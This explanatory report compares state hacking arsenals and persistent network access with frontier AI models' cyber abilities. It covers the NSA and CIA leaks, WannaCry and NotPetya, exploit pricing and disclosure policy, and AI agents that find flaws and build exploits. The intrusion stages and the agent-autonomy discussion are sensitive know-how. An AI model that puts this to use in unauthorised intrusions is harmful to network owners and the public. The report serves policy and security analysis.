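# State exploit stockpiles and network access compared with the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models

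## What are exploits, stockpiles and network access?

Governments break into foreign computer systems to collect intelligence and, less often, to disrupt or destroy something. Their agencies keep two kinds of secret asset: techniques for exploiting software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and hidden footholds in networks they have already entered. The security researcher Max Smeets reported in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) that more than 40 states had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command. Since 2025 the most capable AI models have taken on parts of these agencies' work. They find large numbers of unknown flaws and turn some of them into working attacks. Whether the agencies' assets still outweigh the models' abilities depends on which part of a break-in one measures.

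### Flaws and the code that uses them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what it should not. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never check the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which usually just crashes the program. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve something, such as taking control of the machine. Here, it would be a name written so that the extra characters change what the program does next. The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are different skills, and that an attacker needs both.

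Attackers often need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence, because no single exploit gets past all the defences. For example, a web browser confines the pages it displays to a sealed compartment, so an attacker who takes control of a page still has to break out of the compartment and then get past the operating system's limits.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maker of the software, so no patch (an update that removes the flaw) exists. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards agency, refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability without specifying who is unaware of it. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, lists competing definitions. Under one, the public learns of the flaw before the maker does; under another, the public learns of it before a fix is available,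 whether or not the maker knows. Neither fits the vulnerabilities an agency keeps secret, because the public has not learned of them, so for those the defining feature is that the maker does not know either.

An N-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but still works on systems that have not been updated. Old flaws stay useful for a long time because owners are slow to install patches and makers can be slow to write them. According to Smeets, makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to produce a patch. In December 2016, the Russian hacking group Sandworm attacked a Ukrainian electrical substation with the help of a known vulnerability in its Siemens relays.

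Disclosed flaws usually receive a CVE record, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* describes as descriptive data together with a unique identifier. The identifier lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The program can reserve an identifier before anyone publishes the details, so counts of published records lag behind discovery. They also exclude flaws that a state has found and kept secret. A stockpile is the set of exploits that a state keeps secret for later use. Stockpiled exploits can lose their value because someone else may independently find the same vulnerability (rediscovery) and report it to the maker. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for use.

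### An intrusion from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency wants the design of a new patrol vessel from a foreign shipbuilder. Its analysts work out who holds the drawings and what equipment sits between those people's computers and the internet. They infer from job advertisements and a scan of the company's public IP addresses that it uses a particular remote-access gateway, the device staff use to log in from home.

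The agency buys the same gateway and takes it apart in a laboratory. After some weeks, a researcher finds a flaw in how it handles login requests. The manufacturer does not know about the flaw, so it is a zero-day. Developers build an exploit, but it gives them only a restricted account on the device, so they add a second exploit that lifts the restriction. They run the chain against their own gateway several hundred times, until it works without crashing the device.

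Until now, the shipbuilder could have noticed only the scan. Now an operator sends the chain to the real gateway, through a rented server that nothing links to the agency, and gets in. The drawings aren't stored on the gateway, so the operator has to learn how the internal network fits together, collect an administrator's passwords and move from machine to machine toward the design office, a stage that practitioners call lateral movement. On two of those machines the operator leaves an implant, which is software (in other cases hardware) that lets the intruder return and give orders. If the implants survive restarts and updates and the security staff don't find them, the agency has persistent access, a lasting, hidden ability to enter and use the network. It then no longer needs the exploit chain, and keeps its access even if the manufacturer patches the gateway the next week.

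Finally, the operator copies the drawings out in small amounts, at hours when such traffic looks ordinary. The operator could have used the same access to wipe the design office's files instead.

Security professionals divide an intrusion more finely. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a widely used catalogue of what intruders do, has 14 stages from reconnaissance to impact. The first two cover everything that happened before the operator touched the real gateway, including the work on the flaw and the exploit, and the other 12 come afterwards. This count gives a fair idea of how much of an operation remains once the exploit works, though it is a poor measure of difficulty.

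In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets distinguishes espionage, where the intruder wants to get in and out unnoticed, from "effect" operations, which wipe data or disrupt machinery and which the victim normally notices. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges that observers attribute to the United States and Israel, was an exception. It broke the centrifuges in a seemingly random pattern, and Iranian scientists at first blamed their own mistakes.

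### What a state needs besides exploits

Even the small shipbuilder case needed analysts, researchers, developers, an operator and a rented server. Smeets sorts the requirements of a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and puts people first. Besides the technical staff, linguists and country specialists judge how the people in the target network will react. "Targeteers" nominate targets and assess collateral damage, and front-office staff do jobs such as registering accounts. Some operations also need a person on site. In the Stuxnet case, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped to collect the intelligence and install the malware.

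Operators generally abandon the servers and domain names used in an operation once it has failed. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Other infrastructure, including practice facilities, target databases and maps of foreign networks, is reused across operations and takes much longer to build.

Target knowledge matters most for physical sabotage. Someone who wants to disrupt a power grid has to understand how grids work in general and how that particular grid and its devices work, which requires engineers as much as hackers.

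A state's cyber force may also need permission to operate. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes the British rules. The force, which Britain created in 2020 from intelligence and defence personnel, needs warrants and authorisations under several statutes. Ministers approve its activities, and each plan is reviewed in several stages for feasibility, benefits and risks. Smeets told Hear This Idea that military cyber commands in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands need a parliamentary mandate and may not operate in peacetime, even to spy, which makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. Such rules restrict some states far more than others, and they do not restrain criminals. Where a force needs approval, a faster supply of exploits does not shorten the wait for it.

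### Work on a copy and work on a live network

In the invented case, nearly all the work before the operator first contacted the real gateway took place offline, on a copy of the software that the agency owned. Everything after that took place in a live network that other people were defending. For human hackers this is a change in working conditions, but it may be a much bigger change for AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though definitions differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no threshold for computing power. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 instead counts a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses) as "frontier" if its training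 took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Capability is the better criterion for assessing hacking ability because it concerns what a model can do.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools. The model proposes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on other systems.

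The security researcher Sean Heelan explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) why the offline stages suit agents so well. An organisation can get more results by using more computing power when an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check quickly, accurately and automatically whether it has succeeded. Exploit development meets both conditions. The agent runs its exploit against the copy and checks whether the forbidden action happened, and failed attempts use up only computing power.

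Heelan says that getting in, lateral movement, keeping access and taking data differ from tasks that can be solved by offline search, because some of the search has to happen inside the target. A single wrong action there can end the search, because the defenders may notice, throw the intruder out and perhaps expose the whole operation. Heelan concludes that success at offline search is weaker evidence about how agents will do at these tasks, but not that they will fail.

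Offline and live work sometimes overlap. Some software runs only on its maker's own servers, so outsiders have no copy to practise on. A rich enough attacker, meanwhile, can rehearse live stages in a laboratory. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the United States and Israel mapped the Iranian enrichment plant, rebuilt its installation with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, and tested their code on the replica. A cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, is a cheaper version of the same idea. Militaries train on ranges, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses them to test how far AI agents get. But a replica can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original, and much of that knowledge comes from having already been inside the target.

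### Four yardsticks

To ask whether state arsenals "outweigh" frontier models is to ask several questions at once. Four yardsticks separate them.

| Yardstick | What it measures | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | How many serious unknown vulnerabilities a party can find, in which software and at what cost | Mostly on a copy |
| Building exploits | How reliably it can turn a vulnerability into control of a system with its normal defences switched on | Mostly on a copy |
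| Holding access | Which valuable networks it can already enter, and how long it stays unnoticed | Live network |
| Running operations without human direction | How much of an intrusion a system can carry out while no person chooses the steps | Live network, with practice on ranges |

A lead on one measure does not necessarily carry over to another. An agency that already has implants in a ministry's network may not need a new zero-day for years, while finding a thousand flaws does not by itself give a model access to any network. A state can also run frontier models itself and point them at targets it has studied for a decade, so the two sides are not strictly rivals.

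The last yardstick, autonomous offensive capability, is the ability of a system to carry an intrusion from target to effect without a human directing the steps. In a narrow sense, this capability is old. Stuxnet spread by itself, and Smeets remarks that with self-propagating malware it is difficult to go back once the attacker has committed. But such malware follows rules that its developers wrote in advance, while an agent can choose its next step based on what it finds, including things that nobody foresaw. The amount of human involvement also varies. One operator may choose the target and then leave the agent alone, while another may approve every command.

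### Why the public record is lopsided

Outsiders learn about state arsenals largely from detected operations and from leaks such as Shadow Brokers and Vault 7, which exposed American hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. Successful espionage leaves little for them to find. The leaked tools are now about a decade old, and outsiders can't tell from an agency's silence since then whether it has progressed or fallen behind. The National Cyber Force, for example, conducts operations daily but as a general rule acknowledges none of them, on the grounds that doing so would remove a useful ambiguity and help adversaries build better defences.

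AI laboratories have reasons to publish their models' successes, which both advertise the models and warn of their dangers, but they too disclose only part of what they find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, could discuss only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities the model had found, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. The model searched isolated copies of software with no defenders watching, so the results are relevant to the first two yardsticks and hardly at all to the others.

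To make the withheld material checkable, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of documents on various undisclosed flaws and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can later compare with the full document. They promised to release the documents after disclosing the flaws to the makers of the affected products. A matching hash will prove that the laboratory held the document in April 2026, but it will not show how many attempts failed or which targets the researchers chose not to write about.

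## What did the leaks reveal about state arsenals?

Most of what outsiders know about state stockpiles comes from two American leaks. Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began releasing files from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) under the name Vault 7. The NSA files included working exploits that anyone could test. The CIA files were mostly notes and manuals, which are less dangerous but reveal more about where an agency gets its tools and how finished they are.

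### The Shadow Brokers releases

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted an archive of about 300 megabytes containing exploits and implants for firewalls. They also posted an encrypted file and offered the key to the highest bidder. They promised to release more files publicly if the bids reached one million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. The newest file in the archive was dated October 2013, according to *Is the Shadow Brokers leak the latest in a series?* (2016), a running chronology of the affair. The Intercept soon matched the tools to unpublished documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which removed most doubts that the tools were genuine.

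Observers disagreed about how many exploits the archive held. Jason Healey counted fifteen in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), a Columbia University study he led. Bruce Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* cites another researcher's count of eight. The number of exploits that used zero-days matters more, and Healey gives it as two in one place and three in another.

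The network equipment maker Cisco (2016) traced the exploits for its current firewalls to two vulnerabilities. Cisco had not known about one of them. It had fixed the other in 2011, so that exploit worked only on firewalls that had not been updated. The exploit for the new flaw could give an attacker full control of a firewall, but the attacker first needed access to the right part of the network and a password-like setting. When a Cisco engineer tried it on a newer firewall in a laboratory, it only crashed the device. Samuele De Tomas Colatin reports in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that other people later adapted the code to newer versions.

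An old exploit can still point to a vulnerability in current products. A third exploit targeted a firewall line that Cisco had stopped supporting in 2009. When Cisco's researchers looked for similar mistakes elsewhere, they found one in the software of products still on sale.

At the end of October 2016 the Shadow Brokers published 352 IP addresses and 306 domain names that NSA hackers may have used between 2000 and 2010. In December they offered their remaining tools for 1 to 100 bitcoin each, or 1,000 bitcoin (about $780,000) for the lot. Schneier had dismissed their original auction as publicity. In January 2017 they posted what they called a final message, with 61 Windows files that most antivirus programs failed to detect. They returned on 8 April with exploits for Solaris, an operating system for servers, and followed on 14 April with their most damaging release.

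The April archive contained Windows exploits and the software that NSA operators used to run them. The security company Rapid7 (2017) describes this program, FuzzBunch, as a framework for loading exploits onto target systems. Adam Caudill (2017) likens it to Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testers. With such a framework, an operator chooses an exploit, enters the target's details and chooses what to install, without needing to understand the vulnerability. This lets an agency get much more use out of a researcher's work.

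One tool an operator could install was DoublePulsar, an implant that sits in a computer's memory and accepts further code. Restarting the computer removes it, so it does not provide persistent access on its own. The best-known exploits in the archive were the four in the "Eternal" series: EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. They attacked the Windows service for sharing files and printers, and they worked across a network without the victim having to open or click on anything.

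How the Shadow Brokers got the files is still unclear. NSA officials reportedly told investigators that a former operative had left the tools from the first release on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Several former NSA employees thought an insider was a more likely source. The agency had reportedly known for three years that the firewall tools were compromised. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone using them, found nobody, and did not warn the manufacturers. Healey thinks this may have been a risk plan working as intended. But the sensors could detect the tools only when someone used them, and whoever had taken them apparently kept them in reserve.

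### Which Windows exploits were still zero-days?

By the day of the April release, EternalBlue no longer worked against fully updated computers, although Caudill and others believed it did. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), published that day, discussed the twelve exploits by name.

| Exploit | Status on 14 April 2017 |
|---|---|
| EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy | Patched in March 2017 |
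| EskimoRoll | Patched in 2014 |
| EmeraldThread | Patched in 2010 |
| EducatedScholar | Patched in 2009 |
| EclipsedWing | Patched in 2008 |
| ErraticGopher | Fixed before the release of Windows Vista |
| EnglishmanDentist, EsteemAudit, ExplodingCan | Worked only on versions Microsoft no longer supported |

No exploit on the list was therefore a zero-day against a supported version of Windows. Owners of older versions were worse off because Microsoft no longer routinely fixed flaws in those versions. It made an exception in June 2017, issuing further updates for flaws on the list.

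*Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) dates the theft of the tools to 2012 or 2013 and sorts eight of the vulnerabilities by their status at that time. Microsoft had already patched three. Somebody else used a fourth, EskimoRoll, in attacks that came to light in 2014, and Microsoft fixed it that year. The four Eternal vulnerabilities stayed secret until early 2017, when, by Schneier's account, the NSA itself told Microsoft about them. The agency therefore held at least five serious Windows zero-days at the time of the theft, and outsiders appear to have found only one of them in several years.

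Circumstantial evidence supports Schneier's account of the tip-off. The Shadow Brokers had listed their Windows tools in January, so the NSA had reason to expect the release. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that Microsoft normally thanks whoever finds a flaw but thanked nobody for the March patch. A spokesperson told the site that a request for anonymity could be one reason. If the NSA did warn Microsoft, it gave up four of its best exploits only when it was about to lose them anyway.

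### WannaCry and NotPetya

A patch protects only the computers that install it. By 25 April, eleven days after the release, the security firm mnemonic (2017) was citing reports of the DoublePulsar implant on more than 200,000 machines, where anyone who knew how to send commands to it could use it.

The ransomware WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It encrypted victims' files, demanded payment for the key, and used EternalBlue to copy itself from one unpatched computer to the next. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments, according to the National Audit Office. A security researcher slowed it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

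NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but it was designed to destroy data, and paying did not bring the files back. The attackers planted it in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread inside company networks using EternalBlue and EternalRomance. It also used passwords taken from the memory of infected machines, which let it reach computers that had the March patch. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated total damage at around $10 billion. Western governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors later charged officers belonging to Sandworm, the group behind the 2016 substation attack.

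Neither attack used a zero-day. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry started and more than three months before NotPetya did. The NSA had supplied the hardest part, a reliable exploit for a service that ran on nearly every Windows network, and the attackers added a way in and a destructive payload. The costliest known misuse of a state's stockpile therefore happened after the vulnerabilities involved had become N-days. An estimate of what AI might change would miss attacks like these if it counted only unknown flaws.

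### What was in Vault 7?

WikiLeaks published the first part of Vault 7 on 7 March 2017, which consisted of 8,761 documents and files from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, dating from 2013 to 2016. In a press release reprinted in Common Dreams' *Vault 7* (2017), WikiLeaks claimed that the CIA had lost "the majority of its hacking arsenal", including dozens of zero-day exploits, and that the agency's hacking division had more than 5,000 registered users and over a thousand hacking tools.

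The security journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017) compared the leaked documents to an internal company wiki in which researchers recorded weaknesses in popular products. The documents mostly lacked the code needed to exploit unknown flaws. Many described attack ideas or half-finished exploits with narrow requirements, such as physical access to the device.

Weeping Angel, the tool that drew the most headlines, turned certain 2013 Samsung televisions into listening devices while they appeared to be off. According to the project's notes, someone had to plug a prepared USB stick into the set, and a firmware update blocked this method. Running the exploit also disabled the television's WiFi, a fault the developers were still trying to fix. The documents also listed exploit modules for home routers from several makers and included pages of tests on Cisco's business equipment.

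#### Phones, and who found the flaws

The leak included a spreadsheet of 14 iPhone exploits, which Motherboard's *Apple Says Many of the CIA's Alleged iPhone Hacks* describes in some detail. The spreadsheet covered versions up to iOS 9.2, from 2015, while the current version at the time of the leak was 10.2.1. Apple said it had already patched many of the flaws.

The spreadsheet shows more about where the exploits came from. The NSA had bought one remote exploit and shared it with the CIA, and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had worked on it too. GCHQ had also found a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The FBI had contributed an exploit for iOS 7, and the CIA had found several of its own. Others came from public work by the researcher Stefan Esser and by Pangu, a Chinese team that removes Apple's restrictions from phones. The sources of the wider collection were similarly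 mixed. The Intercept (2017) lists security companies, hacker groups and independent researchers among those who found the exploits that the CIA bought or downloaded.

Two iPhone tools in the files show how much access conditions mattered. One gave temporary access to phones running iOS 8.0 to 8.1.3. The other installed lasting malware on iOS 7 to 8.2, but the operator had to connect the phone to a Mac with a cable. Nobody can work out from the published files what share of the arsenal the CIA bought, borrowed or could use only with physical access to the device, because the spreadsheet covers a single product and WikiLeaks held back most of the code. The files do show that close allies pool exploits, so adding up each agency's holdings would count some exploits twice.

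#### UMBRAGE

The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) describes the CIA's UMBRAGE as a library of short pieces of code that imitated functions of known malware, such as logging keystrokes, wiping data or avoiding antivirus programs. Developers combined them into custom tools because this was quicker and cheaper than writing everything from scratch. The documents don't support WikiLeaks's claim that the UMBRAGE group collected other countries' hacking techniques so that the CIA could leave those countries' "fingerprints" behind and misdirect investigators. Several news outlets repeated the claim, and The Conversation called the group's existence potentially alarming.

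The CIA based most of these snippets on public software, including Dark Comet, a widely available spying tool, and RawDisk, a commercial data-deletion program that attackers had used against Sony in 2014. The agency's developers took care to remove traces that could identify them, but The Intercept found no plan in the files to frame Russia or anyone else. The well-funded agency's heavy reliance on other people's methods suggests that its advantage lay more in combining techniques for a particular target than in inventing them.

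#### The messaging apps

The CIA tools in Vault 7 that could expose encrypted messages attacked the phone, not the messaging apps. Once intruders control a phone, they can read messages on the screen or log what the owner types, so encryption between phones does not stop them. The most widespread error about the leak was that the CIA had broken the encryption itself. It began with a WikiLeaks tweet saying that the agency could bypass the encryption of Signal, Telegram, WhatsApp and Confide. WikiLeaks later clarified the claim, as TechTarget's *Vault 7 CIA hacking weapons include iOS Android and Windows zero days* reports. *Wikileaks and the CIA* (Segal, 2017) adds that such an attack has to target a particular person, unlike the NSA's bulk collection. Strong encryption had pushed agencies toward this slower and riskier work.

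#### What the CIA thought it had lost

The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the agency did not keep adequate records of what users did on the network where it developed its hacking tools. Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not separated from one another. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak, and he was sentenced to 40 years in prison in 2024.

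The task force also doubted WikiLeaks' claim to hold most of the arsenal. It assessed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which contained the final versions of all the tools developed on that network. It reasoned that the folder was better protected and several terabytes in size, and that WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions when newer ones would have been easier to exploit. If the task force was right, some of the clumsy tools in Vault 7 are drafts, and judging the CIA by them would underrate the agency's abilities.

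### How many zero-days does the United States keep?

In the most careful public estimate, Healey concluded with moderate confidence that the US government held dozens of zero-days in 2016, not the hundreds or thousands that many experts assumed. He based this on how many zero-days the government added each year and how quickly it lost them.

Healey estimated that the US government added dozens of vulnerabilities a year to its arsenal before 2014. The NSA had said that it disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, and a leaked budget set aside $25.1 million for buying more. He calculated that such a budget suggested the government as a whole retained between 50 and 250 vulnerabilities a year, depending on their price. In 2014 the White House took over the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and in one later year, probably 2015, the government reportedly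 kept about two of the roughly 100 vulnerabilities under review. Healey concluded with high confidence that annual additions had fallen to single digits.

For losses, he assumed that agencies used up about half their zero-days each year, that makers or other attackers found another quarter, and that unused ones had a half-life of about twelve months. In a simpler model, a stockpile that loses half its contents every year settles at about twice the number added yearly, or about 18 for a state that adds nine. On these figures, much of the 2016 arsenal would have dated from the freer years before 2014.

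The loss rate is the weak point in Healey's estimate. Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, cites a 2017 RAND study of one seller's vulnerabilities, which generally stayed usable for seven years or more. At nine additions a year, each lasting seven years, the stockpile would reach 63. Healey's total also leaves out flaws in military systems and in products that the United States and its allies don't use, such as the Chinese firewalls in the first Shadow Brokers release. Such flaws may be among the most useful for spying on China.

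The April 2017 release came after his study and provides a rough check on his estimate. It added four or five Windows zero-days to the two or three in the firewall files, all from around 2013. A few kits of that size for other kinds of product would still add up to dozens, which fits his estimate. The leaks could not rule out a much larger collection elsewhere.

Healey also argued that if many states kept hundreds of zero-days, defenders would have caught more than the 40 to 54 they counted in attacks in 2015. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites Google figures showing that attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025, or about 96 that year, and 11 a month in 2026. This increase weakens his argument for a low ceiling on the size of state arsenals, but the figures can't provide a new estimate because they combine states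 with criminals and spyware firms and include only detected attacks.

#### The official figures

The government itself has published very little. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 came from earlier years. The office does not know how many the vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

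The page omits the number of vulnerabilities that agencies kept, which is needed to judge the stockpile. If the old 91% rate still applied to new submissions, 29 disclosures would mean that about three other submissions did not lead to disclosure. At a rate of 50%, the number would be 29. The ten older cases are more informative because the review board had decided in previous years to keep those vulnerabilities, so the government held at least ten reviewed zero-days before it disclosed them.

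Even a complete VEP record would miss part of the arsenal. Zetter explains that agencies need not submit vulnerabilities they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under certain arrangements. Sellers insist on these agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to several customers. The FBI avoided review in a different way in 2016, when it paid a reported six-figure sum to unlock a dead San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. It bought the use of a tool without learning how the tool worked, and officials decided they had nothing to review.

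The process is also set by policy rather than law, so each administration can change how strongly it favours disclosure. Michael Daniel, who chaired the review board under President Obama, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because of the large number of vulnerabilities he expects AI to find. A board that once reviewed about 100 vulnerabilities in a year would struggle to give thousands the same attention.

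### What do exploits cost, and who supplies them?

Documents that Snowden leaked suggest that buying vulnerabilities was a small part of the NSA's budget for computer network operations. The agency asked for about $1 billion for these operations in 2013, according to figures that KrebsOnSecurity cites, and the $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities was about a fortieth of that.

Prices have risen since, at least for phones. In 2017 Motherboard reported that surveillance companies were offering more than $1 million for a full iPhone exploit chain. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it sells only to Russian organisations, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for the best chains against iPhones and Android phones. These figures are advertised maximums, which also serve to attract attention. The rise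 still fits the view that phones have become harder to break into, since a chain now needs more separate vulnerabilities than it did ten years ago.

China has a source of vulnerabilities that costs the state almost nothing. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report any vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The same rules restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch exists and from sharing them with foreigners other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

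The VEP applies to vulnerabilities that the US government found or bought, while the Chinese rule collects flaws that others have found and makers are about to fix. An agency that saw these flaws would usually have weeks or months before the patch, so it would gain a steady flow of short-lived exploits more than a lasting stockpile. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day use by Chinese groups. The evidence is circumstantial, because no public document traces a particular vulnerability from a mandatory report to an attack.

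### Exploits that escaped from the trade

States buy many of their exploits from companies, which can also lose them. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the American government and its allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he took at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

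The case provides rare evidence of actual payments. Williams received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or roughly $160,000 per component, although the contracts promised more. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. A component is worth less than a complete chain, but $160,000 is still strikingly far below the $20 million figure for a chain. The case also weakens the idea of a flaw that only one side can use, because a single insider with legitimate access was able to sell the tools outside the few allied governments they were meant for.

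In March 2026 Google's threat researchers described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, and traced its use by three groups. They first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it on compromised Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals working from China were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. The kit held 23 exploits in five complete chains and worked on iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1, which Apple released between 2019 and 2023, but not on phones with current software.

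The kit's spread is well documented, but its origin is less certain. Google did not name a maker and said it did not know how the kit had passed from one group to the next. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Technical evidence links the kit to Operation Triangulation, an earlier campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones. Coruna exploited two of the same vulnerabilities. After studying the code, Kaspersky concluded that one Coruna exploit was an updated version of Triangulation's. Russia's security service had blamed Triangulation on the NSA, without publishing proof.

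An American origin is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed former employees and similarities in code. The claim that Williams sold Coruna requires a further inference. The timing of his thefts and the Russian buyer fit, but the charges against him did not name the kit, and the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian group. Coruna does show that a set of exploits good enough for espionage can reach ordinary thieves within about a year.

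### What the leaks cannot show

The NSA and CIA files are too old to show what either agency holds now, and the newer evidence helps little. Coruna's exploits cover iOS only up to a version released in December 2023, and the only official count is for fiscal 2023. Nearly all the evidence is also American. Little comparable exploit code has leaked from Russian or Chinese agencies, and their arsenals could differ from the American one in both size and kind.

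The leaks also don't include success rates. An exploit file does not record how often operators used it, how many attempts failed or whether the victim noticed. Cisco's laboratory crash and the television with the broken WiFi show that state tools can be fragile, but both are single cases. The manuals give conditions for use but no statistics. This makes a fair comparison with AI models difficult, because a laboratory can report how many of a model's attempts succeeded, but no agency has published such a figure.

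The leaks are also a biased sample of what agencies owned. The Shadow Brokers had tools that someone may have left on an outside server, and WikiLeaks had the less protected parts of a badly run network. Presumably the fewest people can copy an agency's most valuable exploits, so they are less likely to leak. The CIA learned of its loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft. The agency's task force admitted that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

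## How much do states gain from network access they already hold?

Rob Joyce led Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. In January 2016, about six months before the Shadow Brokers' first release, he gave a talk at the Enigma security conference, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), in which he told defenders what made his unit's work harder.

Joyce said that states depend on zero-days much less than people think. The Register (2016) quotes him as saying of big corporate networks that "persistence and focus will get you in", and that other routes, such as known vulnerabilities the owner has not patched, are easier, less risky and more productive. Good Morning America reports that he also rejected the popular idea that a zero-day is a "master skeleton key". He said a patient intruder can come to know a network better than its owners do, because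 the intruder sees what is actually running, while the owners know what they meant to install.

Joyce had reasons to play down zero-days. The NSA was holding the four Eternal exploits at the time, and former employees later told the Washington Post that the intelligence it collected with EternalBlue was "unreal". He was also talking about large corporate networks, which have thousands of users and many forgotten machines. His talk supports the narrower claim that a well-staffed agency can enter most big organisations without using a zero-day, and can save its zero-days for targets it can't enter any other way.

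### What did GENIE pay for?

The Snowden documents allow a partial check on Joyce's claim. They include ODNI's *GENIE*, a budget exhibit for the NSA programme that funded TAO's break-ins. The programme, also called GENIE, was to receive $651.7 million in fiscal year 2013 and have 1,870 posts, about a third of them military. The exhibit also lists the programme's targets for that year.

| Measure | Target for fiscal 2013 |
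|---|---|
| Points of presence worldwide | 85,000–96,000 |
| Active accesses | 9,000–10,000 |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports | 750–800 |

The exhibit does not define these terms. Apparently, a point of presence is a device with an NSA implant, and an active access is one the agency is using. On that reading, the NSA planned to use about one in ten of its implanted devices and to cite fewer than one in a hundred. An uncited device can still be useful, for instance for reaching another machine.

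The number of implants had grown from between 100 and 150 in 2004 to about 21,000 in 2008, and staff could not keep up. In 2011 the NSA tried to use only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines it had compromised, and operators were still controlling them by hand, according to The Daily Dot's *Introducing Genie, the NSA’s $652 million botnet*. The Japan Times (2013) reports that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations that year.

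The NSA therefore had far more access than it could use. But it was short of operators and of ways into the best-protected networks, called "hard targets" in the exhibit. The goals for 2013 included implants that would survive when a target replaced or upgraded its equipment, and new methods for staying inside hard targets.

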